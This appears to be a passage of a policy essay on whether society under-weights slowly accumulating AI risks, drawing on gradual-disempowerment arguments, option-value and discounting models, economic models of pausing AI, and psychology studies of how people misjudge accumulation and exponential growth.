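Because AI companies compete, a halt by one would slow development much less than a halt by all. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 points, just behind the joint leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If any one of these companies had stopped, its customers could have moved to a model of similar ability. The company would have lost revenue and influence while its competitors continued to develop more capable models.

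Dependence can grow even while the models stay the same. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) call a change practically irreversible if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. Electricity meets this test because removing it now would probably cause a catastrophic loss of life. They also describe the related idea of lock-in, where a technology becomes so widely used for some purpose that changing course is extremely difficult. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, is a mild example.

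Most uses of AI probably don't meet either definition yet. A law firm that began using a chatbot in 2025 still employs people who remember how to work without it. After ten more years of use, it might not, even if the chatbot never improved. Halting AI training would do little to prevent this kind of lock-in. Preventing it requires decisions about how AI is used, such as reserving some work for people or testing whether staff can manage when the system is down.

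### Gradual disempowerment

In the most far-reaching version of this worry, people lose influence over society without any AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Voters and consumers steer these systems deliberately, but much of their influence is unintended. A customer can buy coffee mainly because someone needs their work and pays them for it. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did the work, less money would reach ordinary consumers, and producers would have less reason to care what they wanted.

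This premise has some historical support. Several political scientists have found that governments with large oil revenues, which depend less on taxing their citizens, tend to be less democratic. Others dispute that oil is the cause. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes may serve them badly, but strong institutions can prevent this.

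The next premise is that competition will remove people from these roles. Training a human expert takes years, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that lets AI make decisions faster. Employers also pay taxes on human workers and must follow safety rules for them, but few such requirements apply to AI. Expectations can speed up the change. If students believe AI will soon do translation work, fewer will train as translators, and companies will then need the AI because they cannot find people.

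Kulveit and colleagues argue that economy, state and culture will reinforce one another's decline. Citizens might try to protect their jobs through politics, but companies that profit from replacing them could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters. It could also use AI to influence what people believe, making it harder for them to organise.

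People could become richer while this happened. Suppose the resources people control double from 100 to 200 while the whole economy grows from 100 to 10,000. Their share falls from 100% to 2%, even though they can buy twice as much. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. They consider such a loss of influence effectively irreversible and think it could plausibly end in human extinction.

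Halting AI development today would probably prevent full gradual disempowerment, because the argument for it requires AI that outcompetes people in almost every role. Hong's tests at Epoch AI suggest that today's models fall well short of that. Companies would keep replacing people in jobs that existing models do well, but competition would not push them to hand over work that the models do badly. The part of gradual disempowerment that would continue after a halt is therefore much smaller than the part that depends on further progress.

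Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the paper on the forum LessWrong that this kind of failure is implausible if developers find a way to make each AI system do what its designers intend that takes few extra resources, because people could then ask their own AI systems how to protect their interests. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) explains the reasoning behind a similar hope, that if people start with most of the resources and have AI as good as anyone else's, they can copy any strategy for gaining influence and so keep their share. Christiano also listed many ways the assumption could fail.

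This objection is strong for people who own assets or hold secure political rights. It is weaker for others, because a worker with no savings and no vote has little influence for an AI adviser to protect. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, because the designers would still compete with one another. A company's AI might warn the owner that replacing staff will weaken democracy in the long run, and the owner might replace them anyway because a rival is about to do the same.

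Economists also object that people may remain necessary for much longer than the argument assumes. When production has many steps, the steps that machines can't do limit total output. A hospital with instant, perfect diagnoses would still need nurses, and demand for nurses might rise. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which discusses a paper by the economist Charles Jones, predicts that AI's effect on total economic growth will look modest for years, perhaps for a couple of decades. Labour's share of income is a partial test of who is right. A lasting fall from 60% to 40% would support Kulveit and colleagues' second premise, but it would not show that politics and culture were failing as well.

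### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that society will have time to correct its course. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from developing useful products and from adoption by people and organisations, which is much slower. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a single steam engine. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. For example, hospitals that used a widely sold tool for predicting sepsis learned that it missed about two-thirds of cases.

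Fast growth in the number of users is compatible with this view. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for so little time that it assisted with an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The survey is now more than two years old, and models have improved greatly since. But adoption is slow mostly for organisational reasons, and even with a better model, people still have to rewrite a hospital's procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes.

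The more slowly AI is adopted, the more of the change would still be ahead when development stopped. A halt in year four would come a tenth of the way through a forty-year spread, but halfway through an eight-year one. Slow adoption also gives people more chances to see early results and decide differently while plans are still easy to change, just as a planned coal plant is easier to cancel than a working one.

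Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues more about competition than about speed, since disempowerment could also take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that businesses have good reasons to keep AI under control, citing self-driving cars. Uber sold its self-driving unit after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis after a serious accident in 2023, while the more cautious Waymo expanded. Uber and General Motors suffered because everyone could see the accidents. A company that slowly hands its decisions to AI may have no accident for customers or regulators to punish, and may become more profitable.

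### The withdrawal of June 2026

The United States has already forced the withdrawal of two leading models, though only for about nineteen days. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that a directive of 12 June suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models, for all foreign nationals. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company said it would have to disable the models for every customer to comply. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a national security review. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

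The episode is good evidence that a company can quickly withdraw a model that runs only on computers it controls. No government could have done the same with weights that thousands of people had downloaded. The method can also be blunt, since the order was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans.

Withdrawing a model doesn't keep its level of ability out of reach for long. On 17 June, during the withdrawal, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) reported in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 60 for Fable 5. A month later, Moonshot announced the open-weight Kimi K3. The blogger scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 ranked third on the same index, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that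 Moonshot published. By Raschka's measure, the best open model in early December equals the frontier of about 1 September. If the controls had stayed in place, foreigners would probably have had an open model as good as Fable 5 within six months.

The withdrawal is much weaker evidence about whether society could give up AI after coming to depend on it. The directive named only two models, so customers could switch to others, and they knew within weeks that access would return. A harder test would be whether doctors at a hospital that had relied on AI diagnoses for ten years could still find tumours during a month without any capable model. If they could, the hospital would still be able to give up AI.

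## When waiting is the right response

Waiting doesn't by itself show that people give a risk too little weight. If a hospital could still give up AI after relying on it for ten years, its managers would lose little by waiting to see whether the doctors' skills faded. They might regret waiting for proof if the hospital could no longer give up AI by then.

A critic who says people under-weight slowly accumulating risks needs a standard for how much weight a risk deserved. A reasonable standard compares the options people had at the time, including waiting and taking small preparatory steps. The total for each option is what people would spend or give up plus the expected harm that would remain, allowing for what they could learn and undo later. People under-weight a risk if they choose an option with a clearly higher total because they treated the harm as smaller, less likely or easier to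 undo than the evidence suggested. If the best option differs between plausible estimates, waiting may be reasonable. To compare slow and sudden risks fairly, critics also have to apply the same standard to both.

### Harm now and harm later

The timing of a harm enters the total through discounting, which counts a future cost as less than the same cost today:

present value = future cost ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

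At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm of 100 that is 30 years away counts as about 41 today (100 ÷ 1.03^30). One reason to discount is that someone who invests 41 today at 3% will have about 100 in 30 years to pay for the damage. Another is that later people will probably be richer, so losing a given sum will hurt them less. Neither reason shows that a death matters less because it happens later.

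Philosophers and economists disagree about whether to go further and discount people's welfare merely because they live later. The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey called this ethically indefensible in 1928. Defenders reply that without such a discount, people alive today might owe almost everything they have to the vast number who will come after them. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government discounted later welfare by 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity would die out. The economist William Nordhaus used 1.5%. Their other assumptions raised the overall discount rates to about 1.4% and 5.5%. A harm a century away counts for about 25% as much as the same harm today at the first rate, and less than 0.5% as much at the second.

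The dispute matters less for AI harms that may come soon, since a harm five years away still counts for 86% of its size at a 3% discount rate. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) considers a one-off 1% chance that AI will kill everyone in ten years' time. Even if later generations are given no value, he finds that the best policy at a 1% discount rate is to spend 15.8% of national income each year on reducing the risk. Valuing one future generation as large as today's population raises this to 29.5%.

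### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea to environmental economics in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. The usual example, which the OECD's *Quasi-option value* also uses, is a forest that its owner could clear for farming.

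Suppose land is worth 100 as a farm. As a forest, it has a 40% chance of being worth 200, perhaps because a plant there yields a valuable drug, and is otherwise worth 20. The expected value of keeping the forest is 92, so an owner who had to make a final choice today should clear it. An owner who can wait for botanists to study the plants will keep the forest if it is valuable and clear it if not. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 100, or 140, less any harvests lost in the meantime. The extra 40 compared with clearing today is the option value. The owner doesn't need to dislike risk to benefit from it, as Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. But the owner does need to be able to postpone the decision and have some prospect of learning more before making it.

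The forest's owner can be cautious by waiting, because the trees stay standing, but while a government waits to decide whether to regulate AI, companies go on building and selling the technology. That is closer to clearing the forest while the botanists work. Option value can therefore support early restrictions, even for people who think the danger will probably turn out to be small.

The OECD describes two irreversibilities in climate policy. Governments cannot recover money spent on cutting emissions, which favours waiting, and they cannot undo the warming if they fail to cut them, which favours acting early. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action. With realistic estimates, it reports,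 the irreversible damage usually matters more than the unrecoverable spending, which supports a carbon tax soon.

The forest example also assumes that the botanists learn just as much whether or not anyone clears the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning, and the assumption may not hold for AI. Nobody could have measured how chatbots affect schoolchildren before schoolchildren used chatbots. Where people can learn about a technology's effects only by using it, a complete ban would keep the choice open but prevent them from learning what they need to know to make it.

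### Whether to wait or act

A simple example brings these considerations together. Suppose acting now costs 10 and prevents a possible harm of 100, which has a 30% chance of being real. Waiting will reveal whether it is. If so, late action will cost 20 and prevent a share r of the harm. Then:

expected cost of waiting = 0.3 × (20 + 100 × (1 − r))

Acting now costs 10 in every case. Waiting costs 6 if late action prevents all the harm and 12 if it prevents only 80%. The two choices cost the same when r, the share of harm that late action prevents, is about 0.87. The table shows the cost of waiting for other probabilities.

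| Share of harm that late action prevents | 10% chance of harm | 30% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 90% | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 80% | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| 50% | 7 | 21 | 35 |

At a 30% chance, the choice depends on reversibility rather than the size of the trend. If late action prevents all the harm, the loss from waiting is 6 whether the harm would have been 100 or 10,000. A steep trend is a reason to act now only if it changes one of the inputs, for example by leaving so little time that late action prevents less of the harm.

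Discounting can make waiting the better choice. With r at 0.8 and a discount rate of 3% a year, the cost of 12 counts for less than 10 today if it falls more than about six years away. Poor measurement weakens the case for waiting, because the example assumes that people always notice a real harm in time. Even if late action would prevent all the harm, waiting is better only if they have at least an 83% chance of noticing in time. The chance may be lower for a harm as hard to see as lost skill.

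People can also spend a little now to learn or prepare. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, compares full adoption and waiting with a small pilot that teaches a company something about its own needs. A government could do the same with safeguards. If spending 2 now on inspectors and regular tests raised r from 0.8 to 0.95, the total expected cost would be 9.5, less than acting fully or simply waiting.

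*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also repeats a warning from earlier research that a postponed decision counts as a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss and a genuine decision still to make. A government that promises to review its AI policy in 2030 does not have a real option if it has no data to review and no power to change course.

### Early rules can be hard to undo

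Early action can also be hard to reverse. In 1865, the British Parliament required someone with a red flag to walk ahead of steam vehicles on public roads. Legislators had heavy traction engines in mind, but the law also covered the first motor cars, and Parliament didn't free light cars from its restrictions until 1896.

An early AI rule could likewise fail to cover the models it was meant to cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. If methods keep improving at the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could match a model at that threshold two years later with one thirty-sixth of the compute. The Act lets the European Commission change the threshold, which makes this part of the rule easier to correct.

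Acting now is less attractive if the rule would outlast its purpose. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the danger is not real, and that in this case the rule stays in force anyway and blocks benefits worth 10. The expected loss from acting now then rises from 10 to 17, and waiting becomes the better choice whenever late action would prevent more than about 63% of the harm. Rules that expire unless legislators renew them would reduce this loss, but they might expire just as the danger became serious.

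Writers on the forum LessWrong disagree about whether a halt to AI development could become permanent. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investors' momentum drives much of the progress and would be hard to restore after a pause, leaving only cheaper chips to drive AI forward. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026) responds to this kind of worry that people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology, and that the stakes of over-regulation are tiny compared with those of under-regulation.

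History partly supports KatjaGrace's first point. Funding for AI research collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, and recovered both times, though slowly. The second point depends on the danger being extinction. If the danger is lost skill or overloaded courts, too much regulation could easily do as much harm as too little.

### What economic models recommend

Several economists have calculated how fast a society should adopt a technology that might cause irreversible damage. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every industry can switch to a new technology that speeds up growth but may lead to a disaster. Some industries will be unable to switch back afterwards. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming, so the best policy is to start with the least dangerous industries and let the others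 follow as confidence grows.

Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and an average wait of 20 years if it is. Half of the industries using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times what an industry produces. By their formula, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and should take almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

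The surprising result that a better technology should spread more slowly arises partly because the damage grows with the technology's productivity, and partly because an industry that cannot switch back suffers this growing damage forever. In the faster case, the damage grows by 3.8% a year against a discount rate of 4%, so damage in the hundredth year counts for about 82% as much as damage in the first. If people could repair an industry within 20 or 30 years, the case for such slow adoption would be much weaker. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses, and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

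Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns equally fast however widely it uses the technology. They note that a few industries might do well to experiment if early use taught people how to use it safely, and that effective rules against misuse could justify faster adoption in all industries. Their finding that companies adopt too quickly needs weaker assumptions, since it holds whenever companies bear only part of the damage they might cause.

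Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, leaves out learning altogether. AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a fixed chance of human extinction. Society should continue as long as

growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk > value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption per person

For the United States today, the right-hand side is about 6. If the yearly risk is 2%, the left-hand side is 5, and society should stop at once. If the risk is 1%, the left-hand side is 10, and the answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Under one standard assumption, society should go on for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for 55 times as much consumption. Under another, in which extra consumption loses its value faster, society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. A difference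 of one percentage point in the yearly risk can therefore decide whether to stop now or go on for decades, and Jones writes that both risk figures are made up. If AI also helps people live longer, much larger risks become acceptable, because the technology then saves lives as well as endangering them.

The spending figures in Jones's 2025 paper are less fragile, but the best level of spending still falls to zero if the extinction risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is only a fifth as effective as Jones assumes. When Jones varied the assumptions at random ten million times, the best level averaged 8.1% of national income but was zero in a third of the runs.

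In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) propose an adaptive speed limit that works even when a regulator doesn't know how much a company has learned about a technology's dangers. The limit caps how far the company may scale up in each period and changes as evidence arrives. They prove that it gives the regulator the best guaranteed outcome. It allows people to learn both from using the technology and from time passing. The proof assumes that the regulator can observe the technology's scale and enforce the cap, which would be difficult with models that anyone can download.

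Safety research may be more productive later, when better models are available to study, but waiting leaves earlier dangers unaddressed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a policy of putting all of a developer's computing power into safety research first and then resuming development. In Gan's model, computing power quadruples each year, so a developer that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

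If safety research is only just productive enough for this policy to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. The 75% is a judgement by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan's more useful result may be that a regulator cannot promise to limit both danger and delay without a minimum estimate of how productive safety research is.

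### Acting on unreliable probabilities

These calculations are only as reliable as their input probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the chance of human extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact from physics and the number of small impacts. Human extinction from AI has no close precedent and no comparable theory, so estimates of its probability are guesses.

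The guesses also vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Track records don't show which forecasters to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows every event's true probability but never gives a figure below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to expose the error.

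They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such numbers, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept. They favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. If only early action can prevent a harm of 100, the experts' range implies an expected loss of 0.25 to 12. A measure that prevents the harm is worthwhile across that range if it costs 0.2, but only near the top if it costs 10.

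A reader commenting on the essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it. The reader adds that policies should also work if the risk is high. This is a good reply to their confidence about restrictions, but it doesn't answer their point about justification. A government that does nothing is also relying on an assumption about the probability of harm. In the wait-or-act example, if late action would prevent half the harm, waiting is better only when the chance of harm is below about 14%.

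Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is weaker for most slow harms than for extinction. They accept that people can usefully forecast AI's effects on jobs and the economy, because these forecasts don't concern unique events and can be checked. Doctors' performance without AI and workers' share of national income are also measurable, so a government could commit in advance to act if either fell below a certain level.

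Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues for acting before the evidence is in. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50% and calls for a pause now. The estimate, which Irving doesn't claim is precise, reflects several basic disagreements about AI safety that Irving expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. According to Reed's summary of an August interview with Irving, AI companies' safety plans could work, but all the evidence for them comes from models that are still less capable than people in important respects.

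If Irving is right about the evidence, waiting for it has no option value. The OECD says that, in general, delay gains nothing when people cannot resolve their ignorance. A government would then have to decide based on what it knows now, and the possibility of irreversible harm would weigh heavily in favour of caution.

But the claim that answers will come too late doesn't show that the danger is likely, and someone could make the same claim about almost any imagined catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask what the 50% is based on, and deep disagreement among researchers doesn't make each outcome equally probable. Irving also allows that progress towards superintelligence could take 10 to 20 years, which would leave more time to learn.

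The argument is also a problem for a pause. If researchers can find out whether safety methods work on superhuman systems only by testing them on such systems, they cannot find out during a pause. A pause could still help if they used it to develop better theory, study existing models more closely or build institutions that can respond faster. Its value depends on how much of that work they could finish before development resumed.

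## How well people judge gradual build-up

Waiting is a sound choice only if people understand what will happen while they wait. *Cloudy skies* (Sterman and Booth Sweeney, 2002) cites a survey in which most Americans believed that the planet was warming, but most also believed either that nobody should take costly steps until the problem was certain or that "its effects will be gradual, so we can deal with the problem gradually". Waiting is sensible when a room is slowly getting colder, because a heater will warm it within the hour, but it is a mistake when a stock will keep rising after people start to cut the inflow.

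### The matching error

*Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (Sterman and Booth Sweeney, 2007) tested whether highly educated adults understand accumulation. In the study, 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read a short description of the climate and a scenario in which atmospheric carbon dioxide rises a little further, then levels off by 2100. They estimated how much carbon dioxide would be removed naturally each year, then sketched the emissions that would stabilise the level. They were told that emissions were about twice as large as removal, so a correct sketch had to bring the two lines together.

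About 84% of the students drew something that broke the rules of accumulation. Nearly two-thirds thought the level could stabilise while emissions stayed above removal, which is like expecting a bath to stop filling while the tap runs faster than the drain. Three-fifths of the students had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

The students' typical mistake was to copy the shape of the graph. The carbon dioxide level flattened, so they drew emissions that flattened too. Researchers call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows. Cronin and colleagues found the same mistake when they showed 282 MIT students graphs of people entering and leaving a shop and asked them to sketch how many were inside. Almost half the sketches were wrong, and 71% of the wrong ones had exactly the same shape as the inflow or the net inflow.

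Someone who makes this mistake will think they can stop a build-up whenever they like. Suppose a software company receives reports of 100 new flaws a month and fixes 60, so its backlog grows by 40 a month. A manager who keeps the number of reports from rising may expect the backlog to stop rising too, but it will grow by 480 in a year. Even if reports fall to 80 a month, the backlog will still grow by 240 a year. Because the manager overestimates how much of the harm late action can prevent, they will think it safe to wait for trouble before acting.

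### Whether the puzzle causes the mistake

Cronin and colleagues tested whether people fail these tasks because they are bad at reading graphs. They showed 173 MIT students a graph with one line for the number of people entering a department store each minute and another for the number leaving, over 30 minutes. About 95% could say when the most people entered and when the most left. Only 44% could say when the most people were inside, and 31% when the fewest were. The store was fullest in minute 13, when the two lines crossed, but 29% of the students chose minute 8, when it was filling fastest.

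Simplifying the data did not help much, and neither did replacing the graph with a table or a written description. A bar chart worked best, with 69% correctly saying when the shop was fullest. In another version, students could leave an hour-long session once they had answered every question correctly. Only 16% found the fullest minute on the first try, and students needed an average of 4.6 attempts to correctly answer both questions about the number of people inside.

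In the easiest task, ten people enter an empty shop each minute and five leave, and students write down how many are inside after each of the first five minutes. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, but 18 of the 37 students got it wrong, mostly by writing 5, 5, 5, 5, 5.

Sterner, Adawi and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing how and knowing when*, argue that most people understand accumulation but don't recognise when to apply that understanding. They tested 214 people taking a free online course on sustainability. In a multiple-choice version of the carbon dioxide task, 21% picked the right graph out of four, which is no better than guessing. About 45% picked the graph in which emissions levelled off along with the carbon dioxide.

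The researchers then asked some of the same people directly how the inflow and outflow must compare for the level to stop rising. Of those asked about carbon dioxide, 54% were right, as were 70% of those asked about a bathtub. But when the participants went back to the graphs and were not prompted to use this rule, just 28% chose correctly, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

Participants' explanations show other errors besides matching. About 26% matched patterns, while 17% wrote about topics such as population growth and deforestation, and often chose the future they expected instead of the one the question described. Another 7.5% thought emissions must fall below removal to make up for past emissions. They overestimated the cuts needed for stabilisation, so misunderstanding accumulation doesn't always make people complacent.

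Better wording can also lead people to the right answer for the wrong reasons. People did better when Newell and colleagues (2016) reframed the carbon dioxide problem as controlling a debt, but results from a second version, about managing savings, suggested that the improvement was a coincidence. Tools may be more reliable than wording. In *Experience in a Climate Microworld*, people made fewer errors when they could try out different emissions in a simulator while working on the problem.

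### Understanding and support for action

Sterman and Booth Sweeney suggested in 2007 that low support for cutting emissions might be better explained by misconceptions about the climate than by high discount rates or uncertainty. The evidence for this is weak. Sterner and colleagues tried to test whether people who understood accumulation were more likely to support climate policy, but 93% of those who answered the policy question wanted strong action, which left too little disagreement to look for a link. The result does show that people can support strong action without being able to solve the graph task.

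Better understanding may not bring agreement either. Kahan and colleagues (2012) found that Americans with the most scientific knowledge and skill with numbers were the most divided over climate change by their cultural values, and were not the most worried about it. So teaching people how a bathtub fills might improve their reasoning without changing what they want governments to do.

### Growth that speeds up

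People also underestimate exponential growth. In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for an intuitive estimate of its level five years later. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 each year, so the correct answer was around 22,000. In such experiments, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

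Correcting people who mistake exponential growth for linear growth can change what they support, at least in an emergency. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) studied Americans in late March 2020, when coronavirus cases were multiplying. Many participants thought cases were growing linearly, and helping them see that the growth was exponential increased their support for social distancing. This finding may not apply to slower risks, because the danger was already in the news every day and social distancing could start to work within weeks.

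Some experimental evidence supports the suggestion by O'Neill and colleagues that people also misunderstand exponential growth in AI. Nathan Meikle, who teaches business at the University of Kansas, found that people tend to underestimate AI's capabilities because of this bias, according to the university's *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. He also found that people reject the unpleasant implications of rapid progress even when they predicted the rate of growth themselves.

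The second finding is harder to interpret as a mistake, because rejecting an implication is a bias only if the person has no good reason to reject it. Someone can expect a measure of AI progress to double every year and still doubt that the growth will last or lead to disaster. Paul Ehrlich correctly predicted that the population would keep growing, but metal prices did not rise as he expected.

Anyone who plots a quantity on a logarithmic scale, as METR does, can avoid the intuitive mistake by extending a straight line. Determining whether professional forecasters have avoided it requires looking at their track records.

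### Small risks that repeat

When a small risk repeats, people's concern depends on whether they think about one occasion or the total. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) studied attitudes to seat belts, using American accident figures of the time. A single car trip had about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of ending in death and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disabling injury. Over a driving lifetime of roughly 40,000 trips, the chances were about 1% and 33%. People who considered the lifetime figures were more favourable to seat belts than people who considered the single-trip figures.

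Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) similarly found that people saw more danger in a flood risk described over 30 years than in one described over a single year. A flood with a 1% chance each year has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years, so both descriptions can be accurate, but most people can't easily convert one into the other.

The effort of taking precautions adds up along with the risk, so the larger figure isn't automatically the better guide to a decision. A driver who considers the danger over 40,000 trips should also consider the effort of fastening the belt 40,000 times. For AI, the total matters most to whoever is responsible for all the uses. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of a million, a single user could reasonably ignore the risk, but a developer whose chatbot had 100 million conversations a day should expect about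 100 such failures in that time.

Stock-and-flow experiments can't explain all of these difficulties, since they usually require people to combine an inflow with an outflow. *Understanding patterns of accumulation* points out that researchers know much less about whether people can add up an inflow on its own. A manager who sees only a monthly chart of new incidents has to add them up to know the total.

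### Slopes that look like steps

The way a trend is displayed can change how serious it seems. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, recruited 799 Americans and told them about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph of whether the lake froze each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs so that both showed equally strong trends.

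People who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the lake graph would give the higher rating about 61% of the time. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen any temperatures. An experiment with records from five real lakes had a similar result.

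A further experiment suggests why. About 73% of people who saw a lake graph reported seeing a sudden change in the pattern, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The researchers had made the chance of freezing fall at a constant rate, so neither graph contained a sudden change, and Liu and colleagues call the perceived shift an illusion. A gradual change in temperature is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between winters, but a run of frozen years followed by a run of unfrozen ones looks like a break.

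People's feelings about lakes are also part of the explanation. When the researchers replaced "froze" and "did not freeze" with "below 29°F" and "above 29°F", people gave lower ratings if the trend was unclear but similar ratings if it was obvious.

The lake graph made people more concerned, but the experiment can't show that it made them more accurate, because nobody knows the correct rating, from 1 to 10, for how badly climate change has affected a fictional town. The lake graph misled more people on the one question that had a correct answer, which was whether there was a sudden change. Liu and colleagues recommend showing both kinds of graph together where possible. They also note that participants saw eighty years of data in one sitting, whereas people normally live through a trend one year at a time.

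### Getting used to it

People who live through a trend may stop noticing it. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between 2014 and 2016. They compared the number of posts about the weather in places where temperatures had changed by different amounts since the 1980s. An unusually cold week led to more posts, but not in places where such weeks had occurred for more than about five years in a row. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

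Extreme temperatures still made people unhappy after they had stopped remarking on the weather. Posts on other subjects stayed more negative in those temperatures, even after five to ten years of exposure.

A moving baseline of this kind can hide a very large change. If a trend is steady:

apparent change = change per year × age of the baseline in years

Suppose winters warm by 0.03°C a year and people compare each winter with one four years earlier. The apparent change is 0.12°C whether the warming has lasted ten years or a hundred, although after a hundred years the real change is 3°C. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to high-emissions projections and found that about a quarter of the years this century would feel cooler than expected.

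The number of posts measures what people think is worth mentioning, not what they believe or want done. Someone can stop talking about hot summers and still vote for a carbon tax. Moore and colleagues also warn that people may not get used to storms, floods and fires in the same way.

### What carries over to AI

Companies release AI models on particular days, with new names and a list of benchmark records, so even steady progress can look like a series of jumps. If people respond as they did to the lake graph, these releases should make progress in capability more noticeable. A slow harm, such as a gradual loss of skill among doctors, has no release dates and is more like the temperature graph, in which a real trend is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. People would therefore notice gains in AI capability sooner than harms from relying on it, but nobody has tested this prediction.

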